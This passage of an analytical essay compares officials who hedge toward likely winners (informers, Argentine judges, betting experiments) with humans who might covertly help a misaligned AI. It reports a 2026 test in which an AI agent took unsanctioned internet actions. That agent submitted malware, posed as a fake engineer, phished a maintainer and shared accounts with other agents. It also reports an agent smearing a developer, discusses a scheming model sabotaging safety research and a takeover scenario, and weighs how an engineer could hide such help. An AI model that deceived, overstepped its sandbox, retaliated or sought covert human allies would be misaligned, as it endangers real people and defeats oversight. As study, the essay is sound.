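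The IRA had reason to suspect informers, because the British had agents in its ranks. Newsday (2025) reports that Kenova examined about 100 killings and abductions linked to the Internal Security Unit. KRW Law, which represents victims' families, says in its *KRW Statement on Kenova* (2025) that other agents worked inside the unit or had links to it. If so, some of the people searching for informers on the IRA's behalf were informers themselves, and could protect themselves by blaming someone else.

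### Gaps in the record

Postwar interviews, like the purge trials, mostly leave out the people whom either side killed for hedging. Officials who survived can usually describe what they did more reliably than why they did it. Researchers can check a claim like "I kept the men inside that night" against other accounts, but not one like "I always knew the government would fall."

Secret-service files have a different bias, because they cover the people a service recruited. An official who made his own arrangement with a local rebel commander would be absent from them, or a handler may have called him an agent when he saw himself as keeping his options open. Handlers also write for superiors who decide whether an agent is worth the money, so they have reason to exaggerate his value. One military report rated Stakeknife among the most productive long-term agents in Northern Ireland.

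Even Kenova, which cost £47 million, had incomplete files. The Ministry of Defence destroyed original documents about Stakeknife, including two files recording meetings with his handlers, some time between the early 2000s and 2016. No trace remains of the database that the Army built for his reports. MI5, the British domestic intelligence service, found a lot more material only after prosecutors had made their decisions. In February 2026 a parliamentary committee joined the calls for the government to name him. Officially confirming his name would matter to the victims' families, but it would not show whether he first went to the Army out of fear of prison or for money.

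## Measured hedging: judges' rulings and betting experiments

Supreme court judges sign their rulings, so researchers can count how often each judge rules against a government that is losing power. Helmke (2002), in *The Logic of Strategic Defection*, did this for the Argentine Supreme Court between 1976 and 1995. She argues that judges without job security start ruling against a weakening government, even one that appointed them, because they fear its successor.

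Argentine judges had good reason to worry about the next government. The constitution gave them tenure for life, but new rulers routinely replaced them. In the decades after Juan Perón's rule, they lasted 5.6 years on average, compared with 16.3 years for US Supreme Court justices. The army installed a new court after its coup in 1976, and Raúl Alfonsín's elected government replaced that one in 1983. In 1990 the next president, Carlos Menem, gained control of the court by enlarging it and eventually appointed six of its nine members.

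Helmke collected 7,562 individual votes in 932 cases. She included a case if it named the state as a party or named a decree of the current government. She coded each vote as for or against the government, and assigned mixed votes, less than 1 percent of the total, to the side they favoured. The table gives the share of votes against each government.

| Government | Earlier years | Last two years |
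|---|---|---|
| Military, 1976–83 | 36% on average up to 1980 | 48% in 1982, 46% in 1983 |
| Alfonsín, 1983–89 | About 37% | 47% |
| Menem's first term, 1989–95 | Up to 40%, in 1993 | About 25% |

Argentina's military government was visibly in trouble by 1981, when it faced mass protests over human rights and a failing economy. Leading law journals were already debating what would happen to the country's judges. Alfonsín's approval rating fell from 42 percent in April 1987 to 9 percent before the 1989 election. Menem became more popular and won a second term, and the judges ruled for him more often as his re-election approached.

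Helmke estimates that judges were 20 percentage points more likely to vote against the military government in its last two years than before, after allowing for differences between individual judges. The rise under Alfonsín was about 9 points.

Under the military, judges were 15 points more likely to vote against the government in its last three months, when they should have been surest of the outcome, than in its first five years. Helmke found this by leaving out the months in between, when judges were already ruling against the government more often. When she included those months and compared the last three or six months with everything before them, she found no statistically significant rise.

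### Which cases, and why

Judges who want to please the next government should turn against the current one in cases that the next one cares about. Under the military, the rise in votes against the government was largest in cases about its own decrees, at 56 points. It was 23 points when the government had lost in a lower court and appealed, and 16 points when the Supreme Court had to overturn a lower court's decision in the government's favour. In habeas corpus cases, which sought the release of people the military had detained or "disappeared", none of the 11 votes in 1981 went against the government, but 69 percent of the 39 votes in 1982 did.

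The pattern under Alfonsín is less clear. Hostile votes in decree cases rose by 12 points in his last two years, but they had already peaked once in 1986, before his government was in serious trouble. Hostile votes did not rise in cases that the government had appealed.

Helmke tests two other explanations, one of which is that new judges were more hostile than the ones they replaced. Twelve people served on the court under the military, but the four who served both before and during the military's last two years in power also turned against it, by 41 points in decree cases. Under Alfonsín, the court's membership hardly changed.

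The cases might also have changed, for example if a desperate government broke the law more often. This doesn't fit the military period, because the worst human rights cases began reaching the court soon after the coup. Controlling for 19 kinds of legal issue barely changed the result for the military. But for Alfonsín, the rise was no longer statistically significant when all the issues were included separately. It reappeared, at 6 points, when Helmke combined the kinds of case that the government was more likely to lose. The evidence that judges deserted Alfonsín is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they deserted the generals.

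Some judges might have always disliked the military's methods, kept quiet while it was dangerous to object, then ruled as they thought right once the generals could no longer hurt them. This possibility is harder to rule out, because they would have voted the same way as judges who were trying to impress the next government. Judges might also have followed public opinion, which Helmke accepts is difficult to separate from pleasing a government that the public is about to elect.

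The number of votes also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Judges who agree usually sign the same opinion, so five votes can come from a single decision.

### Evidence beyond Helmke's study

Argentine judges seem to have considered the government's current strength as well as its prospects. *Judicial independence in unstable environments, Argentina 1935-1998* reports that judges were less likely to vote against a president who had firm control of the legislature, which he would need to impeach them, and more likely to vote against one with whom they were not politically aligned. Between 2007 and 2015 the court also blocked President Cristina Kirchner's attempts to weaken judicial independence and freedom of expression. *Overruling the Executive*, which draws on 125 interviews, attributes this partly to alliances with political parties, the media and campaign groups. Judges with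 such allies may be able to rule against a president who is still strong.

Research on Russia and Ukraine suggests the opposite. In *Politicized Justice in Emerging Democracies* (2012), Maria Popova examined about 1,000 lower-court decisions from 1998 to 2004. Ukraine's politics were more competitive, so its judges had more reason to expect a change of government. But Ukraine's rulers put more pressure on the courts than Russia's did, and got more favourable rulings. An incumbent that fears defeat needs its judges more, and it can punish them sooner than a challenger can. Popova compares two countries rather than following the same judges as their government weakened, and lower-court judges may be easier to intimidate than supreme court judges. Even so, her findings suggest that officials do not always distance themselves from a government in danger of losing.

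### Why a ruling is only a partial proxy for a secret channel

A judge who rules against the government sends the incumbent and the challenger the same message at once. He doesn't need an envoy, and he has excellent cover because he can say he merely applied the law. He hasn't openly defected either, since he stays in office and can rule for the government the following week.

A judge's rulings are public, so he has a reason to wait until the government is too weak to punish him before ruling against it. An official with a safe secret channel to the new power could start hedging much earlier. The rise in hostile rulings may therefore come well after the first private approaches, if there were any.

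Helmke's counts would also leave out a judge who kept voting for the generals while promising the opposition his help, and would include one who voted against the generals purely out of principle. The counts are strongest as evidence that officials adjust their behaviour to a government's prospects when they can do so legally.

It is unclear whether this helped the judges much. None of the military's judges kept a seat on the court after 1983, although their late rulings may have helped protect them from something worse. Three of Alfonsín's five judges stayed on under Menem, but in an enlarged court where his appointees had a majority.

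### Hedges that people overlook

Laboratory experiments can test whether people notice a chance to hedge when loyalty and fear are not involved. Economists became interested in this because they often pay participants both for how they do in a game and for correctly predicting what other players will do. A cautious participant could take a risk in the game and insure against it by predicting a worse outcome than they really expect.

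Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008), in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, tested this with groups of ten people playing a two-player game. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 10 units of experimental money, or trust the second player. If the second player cooperates, both get 14. If he doesn't, he gets 17 and the first player gets 7. Each person chose a move for both roles and guessed how many of the other nine would cooperate as second player. A perfect guess earned 15 units and the worst possible guess earned nothing.

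Suppose a participant trusts the second player and guesses that all nine others would cooperate. She earns 29 units in total if all nine would, but only 7 if none would. If she guesses four instead, she earns 24.4 in the first case and 19 in the second. The lower guess reduces her earnings by 4.6 units if all nine would cooperate, but raises them by 12 if none would.

Some participants were paid for both the game and the guess, so they could hedge. For others, the computer randomly picked one of the two to pay for, which made hedging pointless. If people were hedging, the first group should have trusted more often or made more pessimistic guesses than the second, but they did neither. Describing a similar choice as a financial investment made no difference.

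Blanco and colleagues qualified this conclusion in their final results, published in 2010. Many participants did hedge when the opportunity was easy to see and the incentive was strong. Some also expected others to hedge and changed their own choices accordingly.

These participants had nobody to betray, so those who didn't hedge had probably either not noticed the opportunity or not thought it worth the trouble. An intelligence chief who meets foreign agents every week is unlikely to overlook the chance to make a private deal, but a provincial tax inspector might not think of it until a cousin suggests it. A rumour that his colleagues have made such deals could also prompt him to make one, even if the rumour is false.

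### Fans who refuse free money

People may also turn down a hedge they understand. In *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2018) offered American voters and sports fans bets against the candidate or team they supported, which would give them some money as consolation if their side lost.

A week before the 2000 presidential election, researchers offered bets to more than 100 business students at the University of Chicago. They adjusted the bets to each student's own forecast, as Morewedge explains in the New York Times article *Why You Should Bet Against Your Candidate*. A student who gave Al Gore a 75 percent chance and George W. Bush a 25 percent chance could choose $10 if Gore won or $30 if Bush won. By her own estimate, both bets were worth $7.50 on average, so her belief that Gore was more likely to win was not enough reason to bet on him.

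*Putting All of Your Eggs in One Basket* (Morewedge, 2015) describes the clearest test. Researchers offered college basketball fans $5, or something of similar value, if their team lost the game they were about to attend. A slight majority accepted, but disloyalty deterred the other 46 percent, even though they would lose nothing if their team won.

The researchers concluded that the fans refused the bet because taking it would have made them feel less loyal. Optimism about the result did not explain their refusal, and the same people readily accepted other gambles. *Most people won't bet against favorite candidates, teams*, a summary of the research by The Journalist's Resource, adds that the researchers found no evidence of superstition and that fear of reprisals did not explain the reluctance. Fans were also happy to profit from the misery of the other team's supporters.

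*Does it Pay to Bet on Your Favourite to Win?* (Kossuth, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2020) cites two replications, one with hockey and one with soccer. Its own experiment followed 94 University of Warwick students through six England matches at the 2018 World Cup. All had named England among their three favourite teams. Before each match, the researchers gave some students £3 to keep or bet at a bookmaker's odds. For others, the researchers bet the £3 on either England or its opponent, chosen at random.

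In 192 free choices, the students bet on England 52.6 percent of the time and on its opponent only 17.2 percent of the time. In most of the remaining choices, they kept the money. A £3 bet on Tunisia to beat England would have paid £27. Unlike the American basketball fans, these students had to give up £3 to bet against their team, so the two groups' refusal rates are not comparable. Keeping the money was also a mild hedge, because it guaranteed the students something if England lost.

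When England lost, the happiness of students who had bet on England fell by 0.5 to 0.9 points more, on a seven-point scale, than that of students who had kept the money. When England won, the students who had bet on England were no happier than those who had kept the money. Students whose money the researchers had placed on the opponent did not become noticeably less happy when England won. Disloyalty may therefore feel worse in advance than afterwards, at least when somebody else made the choice. If the same were true of officials, they would find the first secret message the hardest to send.

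Strong attachment doesn't always prevent hedging. *An Investigation of Highly Identified Fans Who Bet Against their Favorite Teams* draws on a survey of 190 people and two focus groups to describe devoted fans who bet against their team because a defeat would hurt so much. The study's aim was to explain why fans do this, so it provides little evidence of how common such fans are.

### What disloyalty costs

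These experiments suggest that the expected-value model overestimates hedging among officials who identify strongly with their side. The model assumes that an official notices the opportunity to hedge and takes it whenever he expects to gain from it. This assumption is less accurate the more disloyalty bothers him.

Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an experiment in which sports fans valued winnings from bets unrelated to their own team 17 to 27 percent less than winnings from bets on it. The discount could reach 47 percent for teams that were doing badly. If an official discounted his gain from hedging by 27 percent, then at a 5 percent detection risk he should hedge once the challenger had about an 18 percent chance of winning, compared with 13 percent without the discount. At a 47 percent discount, the threshold would be about 24 percent. Betting against one's own side probably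 feels worse than betting on strangers, so the true discount could be higher.

A discount of this kind would delay hedging but not prevent it. Fans who turn down a free $5 seem to be doing something different, because a percentage discount would still leave the money worth something. They behave as if disloyalty had a fixed cost of more than $5. Most participants in Morewedge's research became more willing to hedge as the payment grew, which suggests that many of them would hedge for enough money.

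They were also more willing when the money would go to charity. An official may likewise find it easier to contact the enemy if he can tell himself he is doing it for his soldiers or his family, or to spare his country needless destruction, as Generals Westphal and Blaskowitz hoped to. But he also has to betray people he works with every day, and *Disloyalty aversion* reports that people are more reluctant to bet against those close to them than against themselves.

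Officials may also be less attached to their government than fans are to their team. Fans choose a team for pleasure and usually keep supporting it when it loses. Many officials serve a government because it pays them, or because it took over the ministry where they already worked. The judges Helmke studied may have felt little loyalty to the governments they turned against, even though those governments had appointed them.

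### Small stakes and no punishment

It is hard to tell from choices over £3 or $5 what people would do if their lives were at stake. Simmons and Massey (2012) raised a similar objection to earlier research on fans' optimistic predictions, doubting that people with strong hopes would set them aside to gain $1. A fan who turns down $5 loses little and can enjoy feeling loyal, but an official who expects the challenger to shoot him might decide that the feeling isn't worth the risk.

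Punishment could push the results in the opposite direction. Participants in these experiments did not risk prison or endanger their families by taking a bet. An official who would overcome his distaste for disloyalty might still be too frightened to hedge, especially if he had seen a colleague punished. Researchers could not ethically threaten participants with anything comparable, but they could fine people caught hedging and vary the chance of being caught.

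The experiments also made hedging unusually easy by guaranteeing payment. A fan who bet against his team could trust the researchers to hand over the $5, whereas an official has to trust an enemy who will no longer need him after winning. An experiment that let the winner decide whether to pay would be closer to the official's situation. It could also show whether the people who refuse a guaranteed reward out of loyalty are the same people who would refuse an uncertain one out of caution.

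## Surveys and incidents: how people behave toward AI systems now

Some people say please and thank you to chatbots in case AI takes over and remembers who was polite. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* describes this as a running joke that dates from ChatGPT's release in 2022. Pollsters have since included the joke in surveys, and journalists have reported the answers as a count of people who are polite to protect themselves in a robot uprising.

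### Polite just in case

The publisher Future surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom in December 2024. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, published on a site that Future owns, reports that 18 percent of polite American AI users were polite in case of an uprising. This group made up 12 percent of all American AI users. GovTech's *How many people are polite to AI* instead gives 12 percent as the share of polite American users. It also reports that 82 percent of polite American users were polite because it is nice, which leaves 6 percent unaccounted for.

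| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 510 | 518 |
| Use AI | 51% (about 260) | 45% (about 233) |
| Polite, as a share of AI users | 67% (about 174) | 71% (about 165) |
| Polite in case of an uprising, as a share of polite users | 18% (about 31) | 17% (about 28) |

So about 60 of the 1,028 people surveyed, or 6 percent, gave this answer. Even if the American users were a random sample, the margin of error on their 12 percent would be about 4 points either way.

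Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* attributes the 18 percent to Future's previous poll and reports a fall to 12 percent. It also reports that the share of users who were polite for other reasons rose from 49 to 55 percent. Those figures put the total share of polite users at 67 percent in both polls, but TechRadar reports that American politeness rose by 3 percent between them. Either one article is wrong or they describe different groups of people. If the fall did happen, it could still be chance, because the samples were so small.

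Tom's Guide calls the fear "tongue-in-cheek", and someone could have picked the uprising option because they found it funny, without being nervous. Respondents also seem to have been limited to one answer, since the shares add up to 100 percent, so someone who was polite out of habit and also slightly nervous about the future would have had to choose between the two.

Talker Research got a higher figure with a vaguer question. In June 2024, 39 percent of the 2,000 Americans it surveyed thought that our past behaviour toward AI would be taken into account one day. The published results don't specify by whom, so some respondents may have imagined a vengeful machine and others an employer reading old chat logs. When Talker asked polite users for their reasons, 68 percent said that was just how they are and 29 percent said everyone deserves manners, human or not. The sample came from people who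 take online surveys for small rewards, and Talker did not weight it to match the population.

In March 2026 Talker Research polled 2,000 American office workers for a company called TripleTen, and 86 percent said they say please and thank you to AI. One respondent hoped our "robot overlords" would remember the courtesy, but Talker Research did not report how many agreed.

People may not accurately report how polite they are to AI. In Future's survey, two-thirds of American AI users said they were always polite. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* reports that six months later, YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, and over 40 percent of the Americans said they rarely or never used polite expressions with AI. These results conflict unless politeness meant different things in the two polls. The article mentions no question about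 fear.

These polls are also getting old. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024. The newer users may be less likely than early enthusiasts to joke about robot uprisings, or more worried about them.

There is also little academic evidence on fearful politeness. *To thank AI, or not to thank, that is the question* (Zhu and Chu, 2025) reports a study of 287 answers to a question about whether to thank AI on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. About 64 percent of the answers were in favour, 21 percent against and the rest mixed or conditional. Among supporters, the most common reason was that thanks would lead to better results, better models or a better human future, closely followed by "just-in-case thinking".

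The precaution therefore looks fairly common among people who argue for thanking AI, but they were writing for an audience, and Zhu and Chu call this kind of answer almost satirical. Some opponents of thanking AI were also afraid, but they thought being too nice to it might bring dangers such as losing their jobs to it.

### Why a thank-you is not a double game

Thanking a chatbot is less of a hedge than the provincial governor's letter of condolence to the rebel leader. The governor wrote secretly to a particular enemy of his government and could have been punished for it. A chatbot user hides nothing from the company that runs the chatbot, and the company may even welcome the politeness. KTVZ quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in April 2025 that the electricity used to process users' polite words had been "tens of millions of dollars well spent".

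Because this courtesy has no downside, it is almost no evidence of what people expect to happen. In the expected-value model, where p is the chance of an AI takeover, hedging with no risk of detection is worth 10 − 8p and loyalty is worth 10 − 30p, so hedging is better whenever p is above zero. People therefore have enough reason to type "thank you" whether they put the chance of a takeover at one in a million or one in two.

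Even then, the thank-you has to make some difference to how the AI would treat the user. Prindle Institute (2025) compares such politeness with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. A hostile AI would be very bad but not infinitely bad, so more likely concerns can outweigh it. Since a takeover is improbable and a few polite words would probably have little effect on it, the article doubts that there is a compelling argument from probabilities. Nor has any AI promised the user anything in return for her manners.

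A pollster could distinguish users who are joking from those who are worried by asking them to pay, much as the betting experiments measured loyalty in money. The pollster could offer users a permanent record of their courtesy for $5 a month. Those who paid would be taking the possibility seriously, though they would not be betraying anyone.

### Would people help an AI or report it?

None of these polls asks whether people would obey, help or report an AI that was acting against its developers. The closest question is in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public. It asked respondents to imagine working at a tech company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model has subjective experience. They then rated how much they would support or oppose the project, from −2 (strong opposition) to 2 (strong support).

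Some respondents learned nothing more. Others read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, or that it had none.

| What AI researchers read | Average rating | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.52 | 20% |
| The company has safeguards | 0.54 | 18% |
| The company has no safeguards | −0.60 | 56% |

A majority of the AI researchers thus said they would oppose their own employer's project for the sake of the model. Such opposition could affect secrecy inside a laboratory, but the question didn't cover how they would act on it. They could complain to a manager or resign, neither of which is covert. They would also be acting out of pity for the model rather than a hedger's fear that it will win.

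Researchers have also tested how helping an AI affects people's own well-being. In *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (2025), an agent named Chati greeted participants, thanked them for filling in a questionnaire and asked some of them for their opinions on developing a messaging app. The researchers kept the task easy so that nobody would refuse because they felt incapable. Chati was asking for what the researchers wanted, so nobody had to choose between the agent and the people who ran it.

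A survey question about hedging would need to force that choice, as in this example: "You work at an AI company and discover that a model has copied itself to an outside server. It asks you to tell nobody, and says it will remember what you did. Do you report it today, wait to see what happens, or keep quiet?" Most people would probably choose the first answer because it is what a decent employee would say, but not all of them would mean it.

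Social scientists use list experiments for questions that people are reluctant to answer honestly. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a sensitive one, such as "I would keep quiet if a powerful AI asked me to." If the average count is 2.0 in the first group and 2.1 in the second, about 10 percent agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to admit to it. The method needs a large sample, and it would still measure only what people imagine they would do.

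### The maintainer and the fake engineer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the capabilities of advanced AI, was testing the agent at the time. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute tested seven models on simulated computer networks, where an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

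In the most serious case, described in SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a Mythos 5 agent found a software developer whose email address used a domain that also appeared in the records of its test environment. The agent wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's projects would give it control of a system it was supposed to break into. One of these projects was myNetwork, a network-scanning program on the code-sharing site GitHub. Under the name miraholt31, the agent proposed an update to myNetwork that contained hidden malware.

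Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his résumé, noticed the malware and posted a warning. The agent altered the code and claimed the malicious part was left over from private testing. It also opened a second account as Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to vouch for the update and urge the maintainer (the developer in charge of the project) to accept it. It then sent the maintainer emails meant to steal login details so it could approve the update itself.

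Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to help check it. The code turned out to be malware. The maintainer agreed with Demir and rejected the update "for security reasons".

Demir didn't know that he was arguing with an AI. He assumed that miraholt31 was human because it was lying to him. Reuters couldn't reach the maintainer, so what they thought is unknown. They knew by the end that the code was malicious, but most likely they also believed that the dispute was between humans. Both accounts claimed to be people, and AISI and GitHub notified the users involved only after AISI had discovered what its agents were doing.

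A person in that position cannot hedge toward an AI, whatever they decide. If the maintainer had given in, they would have been like a prison governor who releases a rebel because of a forged order. The governor has helped the rebels without seeking anything from them in return.

The agent didn't offer the maintainer a bargain either. Its only reported offer of cooperation was to other AI agents working on the same challenge. It left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. To learn whether people would hedge, we would need to know how a maintainer responds to an agent that admits what it is and promises something in return for help.

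It is also doubtful that the agent was a challenger in any strong sense. According to AISI, it was trying to finish its assigned task. In some runs a faulty prompt led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, though other agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. The institute's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, leaves open how far the model recognised that the people were real.

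Most of what the public knows about the agent's reasoning comes from AISI, which designed the flawed test. AISI declined to give interviews, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but it has said it will ask METR, which evaluates AI models, for an independent review. The argument on GitHub is better documented, because Reuters checked Demir's account against archived messages and emails from the time.

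### Looking for a willing helper

AISI's report and the accounts by Reuters and SC Media do not describe anyone knowingly helping the agent, so the July incident is not an example of covert help. It also cannot show whether anyone has secretly helped an AI against its operators elsewhere.

The people involved mostly exposed the agent. Demir posted his warning publicly. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. A week later, the institute published an account of its own mistakes.

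Notebookcheck reports that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer developer for the charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent, which then published a blog post attacking him with made-up allegations. He had more reason to be cautious than Demir, because the agent had already retaliated against him. He still described the affair in two public posts and didn't try to placate the agent. But he had little reason to think it would ever have power over him, so his situation was not much like that of an official facing an advancing army.

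Reports like these would not include anyone who hedged without being detected. A user who helps a chatbot evade its filters for fun isn't hedging, because he expects nothing from the chatbot later. An engineer who ignores a suspicious log might be hedging, but observers couldn't tell him apart from a colleague who never opened it.

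## Arguments for and against covert hedging toward a misaligned AI

The July 2026 incident involved no willing helper, so whether anyone would secretly court a misaligned AI is still a matter of speculation. Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds a log suggesting that a model has been hiding something from its overseers. She would much rather humans stayed in charge. To hedge, she would have to believe that the AI might win, find a safe way to deal with it, offer it something useful and trust it to repay her.

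### Believing in the challenger

An official who hedges toward rebels knows that they exist and want to win, but the engineer has to guess whether the same is true of a misaligned AI. If the AI hides its aims well, people have no reason to fear it, so they won't seek protection from it.

*Making deals with early schemers*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, opens with a story that illustrates this. In March 2028 a company's model, CoCo-Q, wants to seize power but knows it would fail. It mostly does as it is told but occasionally sabotages safety research. The safety team can't tell whether it is scheming (pretending to cooperate while pursuing its own goals), and managers see no reason to slow down because there has been no major incident. In December the company deploys a more capable model, CoCo-R, which leads to an AI takeover. The staff in this story have little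 chance to hedge, because they don't know at first that they have an enemy, and it may not need them by the time they find out.

However, some staff would know more than others, as the engineer does because she has seen the log and her managers haven't. She doesn't need to be certain that the AI is hostile, because a hedge that takes little effort or risk is worth making even at modest odds. The AI could also tell her that it is hostile, but that would be a serious risk for it, since she might report the conversation and the company might then retrain or withdraw it. A rebel commander risks less by writing to an official, because he loses only a messenger if the official turns out to be loyal.

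She would also have to think that the AI could win, and its chances might change very quickly. Redwood Research defines an early misaligned AI as one with no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. It guesses that an AI's prospects improve drastically once AI systems can do all the work of AI research. In the expected-value model, an official facing a 5 percent detection risk should start hedging when the challenger's chances reach 13 percent. If an AI went from 1 percent to near certainty in a few months, few people would have time to notice, decide and act. Slower progress would give them more time, but also give the company more time to discover the problem.

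### Contact at work

The engineer needs no go-between or cover story, because talking to the AI is her job. She could discuss almost anything with it between ordinary tasks, whereas General Westphal's go-between had to look for a routine reason for the general to travel to Italy.

The company may keep a record of what she writes, though, and can search it years later. Her risk of being caught therefore depends more on whether anyone ever reads the conversation than on whether anyone sees her with the AI. The record may also be her only evidence that she helped, so she would want it to survive until the AI wins without anyone at the company reading it before then.

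It is also unclear whom the engineer would be dealing with. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article about proposals to bargain with AI systems, asks whether an agreement with one chat session would bind the underlying model or its other sessions. Redwood Research notes that, by default, an AI forgets a negotiation when it ends, so the engineer might reach an understanding with something that will soon have no memory of her. Badoglio's envoy Castellano arrived in Lisbon without written authority, but unlike the AI, he could go home and report on the talks.

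The AI and the person hedging toward it would both have reason to suspect a trap. Researchers often put AI systems in invented situations to see how they behave, so a model might take a sympathetic engineer for another test. If it confided in her, she might wonder whether the company was testing the model or her. She could protect herself by reporting the AI first, much as General von Vietinghoff almost reported Wolff to Berlin in 1945 after one suspicious approach from a supposed Englishman.

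### The value of doing nothing

The simplest way for the engineer to help the AI is to say nothing. In Redwood Research's story, the humans' main mistake was failing to learn that CoCo-Q was misaligned. Had they known, they would have been more careful with CoCo-R. The proposal is to pay an AI for this kind of evidence, so an engineer who ignores the log is withholding something her employer badly wants.

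Delay could be almost as useful. If she puts the log aside for a month and the company releases a new model in the meantime, her warning may come too late to affect the release. She could easily explain the delay innocently, because engineers are busy and most odd logs mean nothing.

The AI couldn't be sure what her silence meant either. It might be able to see that she opened the file, but not why she closed it again. Wolff proved his good faith by releasing two prisoners whom the Americans could identify at once, while the engineer has only stayed silent. The safest favours are the least likely to be rewarded, because to get credit she would have to tell the AI what she had done, which would create evidence against her, or do something more conspicuous.

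She might also stay silent for reasons unrelated to the AI. A warning could delay a launch, annoy her manager or make her look foolish. A misaligned AI benefits from her silence whatever the reason, and widespread silence could harm the company even if no employee is hedging.

One engineer's silence may not matter much if other people and automated monitors are watching the same model. But if each person assumes that someone else will report a problem, their small omissions could add up, as they did among the South Vietnamese militia commanders who left the tax collectors alone.

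### Why a winning AI might pay

An AI that had taken over would have even less reason than a human conqueror to reward the people who had helped it. It might not need the engineer's skills, and it might have no enemies left to impress with its generosity. Unlike the captains in Myerson's model, she could not remove a ruler who cheated her.

On the other hand, an AI in control of the world's industry could keep a thousand helpers in luxury with a tiny share of its resources. It would still need a motive to reward them. Caring slightly about people, or about keeping its word, would probably be enough, but an AI that cared about neither would consider even a small reward a waste.

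In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI startup, expects AI systems whose goals differ from ours to seek legal rights and trade with people instead of overthrowing human institutions. In an online exchange with him, another participant imagined living under an oppressive alien species that was building AI. The participant said he would probably side with the AI if the aliens were as bad as humans at coordinating and keeping promises. He would expect a decent chance of a reward from the AI, while the aliens would probably fail to repay him even if the individuals he dealt with meant well.

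He was explaining why today's AI systems might prefer to help future AI systems, but his reasoning also applies to a human helper. Barnett answered that if AI systems can credibly reward people for cooperating, they can do so under ordinary law. They could sell their labour, own property and become managers. Humans might grow very rich while gradually losing influence.

A third participant objected that it would be hard to tell such an AI from one that only pretended to be peaceful. He compared the pretender to a merciless sociopath who never ages and can copy himself. It might keep every small promise until humans could no longer punish it, then break the large ones. This is Myerson's problem again, and a record of good behaviour under supervision does little to solve it.

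Even if Barnett is too optimistic, his argument is a problem for a hedger. If an AI's promises are reliable enough to justify the risk of helping it secretly, it should also be able to bargain with people openly. The engineer's hedge works only if the AI would betray its developers but not her. Such an AI could exist, just as some rebels faithfully repay their debts, but she would need good evidence that she had found one.

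Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that whether an AI seizes power depends more on how far it respects law, property and cooperation than on how good its long-term goals are. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that training had failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad. The AI might still want people to flourish, and treat them well for that reason. But then it would presumably treat the engineer's loyal colleagues well too, and she would have gained nothing by risking her career.

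The AI that makes the promise may also not be the one that takes power. Companies replace their models, and Redwood Research expects more capable successors to displace an early misaligned AI. It considers three ways in which a successor might serve its predecessor's interests: by happening to have the same goals, by choosing to repay past help, or because the predecessor had influenced its training. It doubts that an early AI could count on any of them. If the early AI can't rely on its successor, the engineer has even less reason to expect that successor to keep the early AI's promise.

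### Roko's basilisk

An early argument for helping a feared future AI relied on a threat. *Roko's basilisk*, an encyclopedia entry about the argument, recounts that a user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. He suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known about the dangers facing humanity but had not given all their spare money to reduce them. The AI would be benevolent overall, and would make the threat so that people would help create it sooner and it could do more good. Roko meant this as a reason not to build such an AI.

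The argument depends on how a later agent could influence an earlier one. Suppose Alice is alive now and Bob is an AI that someone will build later. Bob will treat her well if she left him money and badly if she didn't. If Alice knows exactly how Bob will decide, she has a reason to leave him money before he exists.

Under causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what it causes, Bob would not bother to punish her, because nothing he does can change her past decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had proposed an alternative called timeless decision theory, which also considers how decisions can be connected when neither causes the other.

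In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But if the players are exact copies of each other, they will make the same choice, so each will get $10 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect. Timeless decision theory therefore recommends cooperating. Roko applied the same reasoning to blackmail. If Alice can predict Bob accurately, her prediction and his decision are linked like the choices of two copies.

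Most LessWrong users rejected the argument. Their main reply was that punishing people afterwards would use up the AI's resources and gain it nothing, since it would already exist. In 2014 Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle but did not think it settled the matter, because the objection is also open to doubt under theories that allow cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. He added that nobody on Earth knew enough about a future AI to be in Alice's position, even if they wanted to be. An AI would also do best if people believed the threat and it never had to carry it out.

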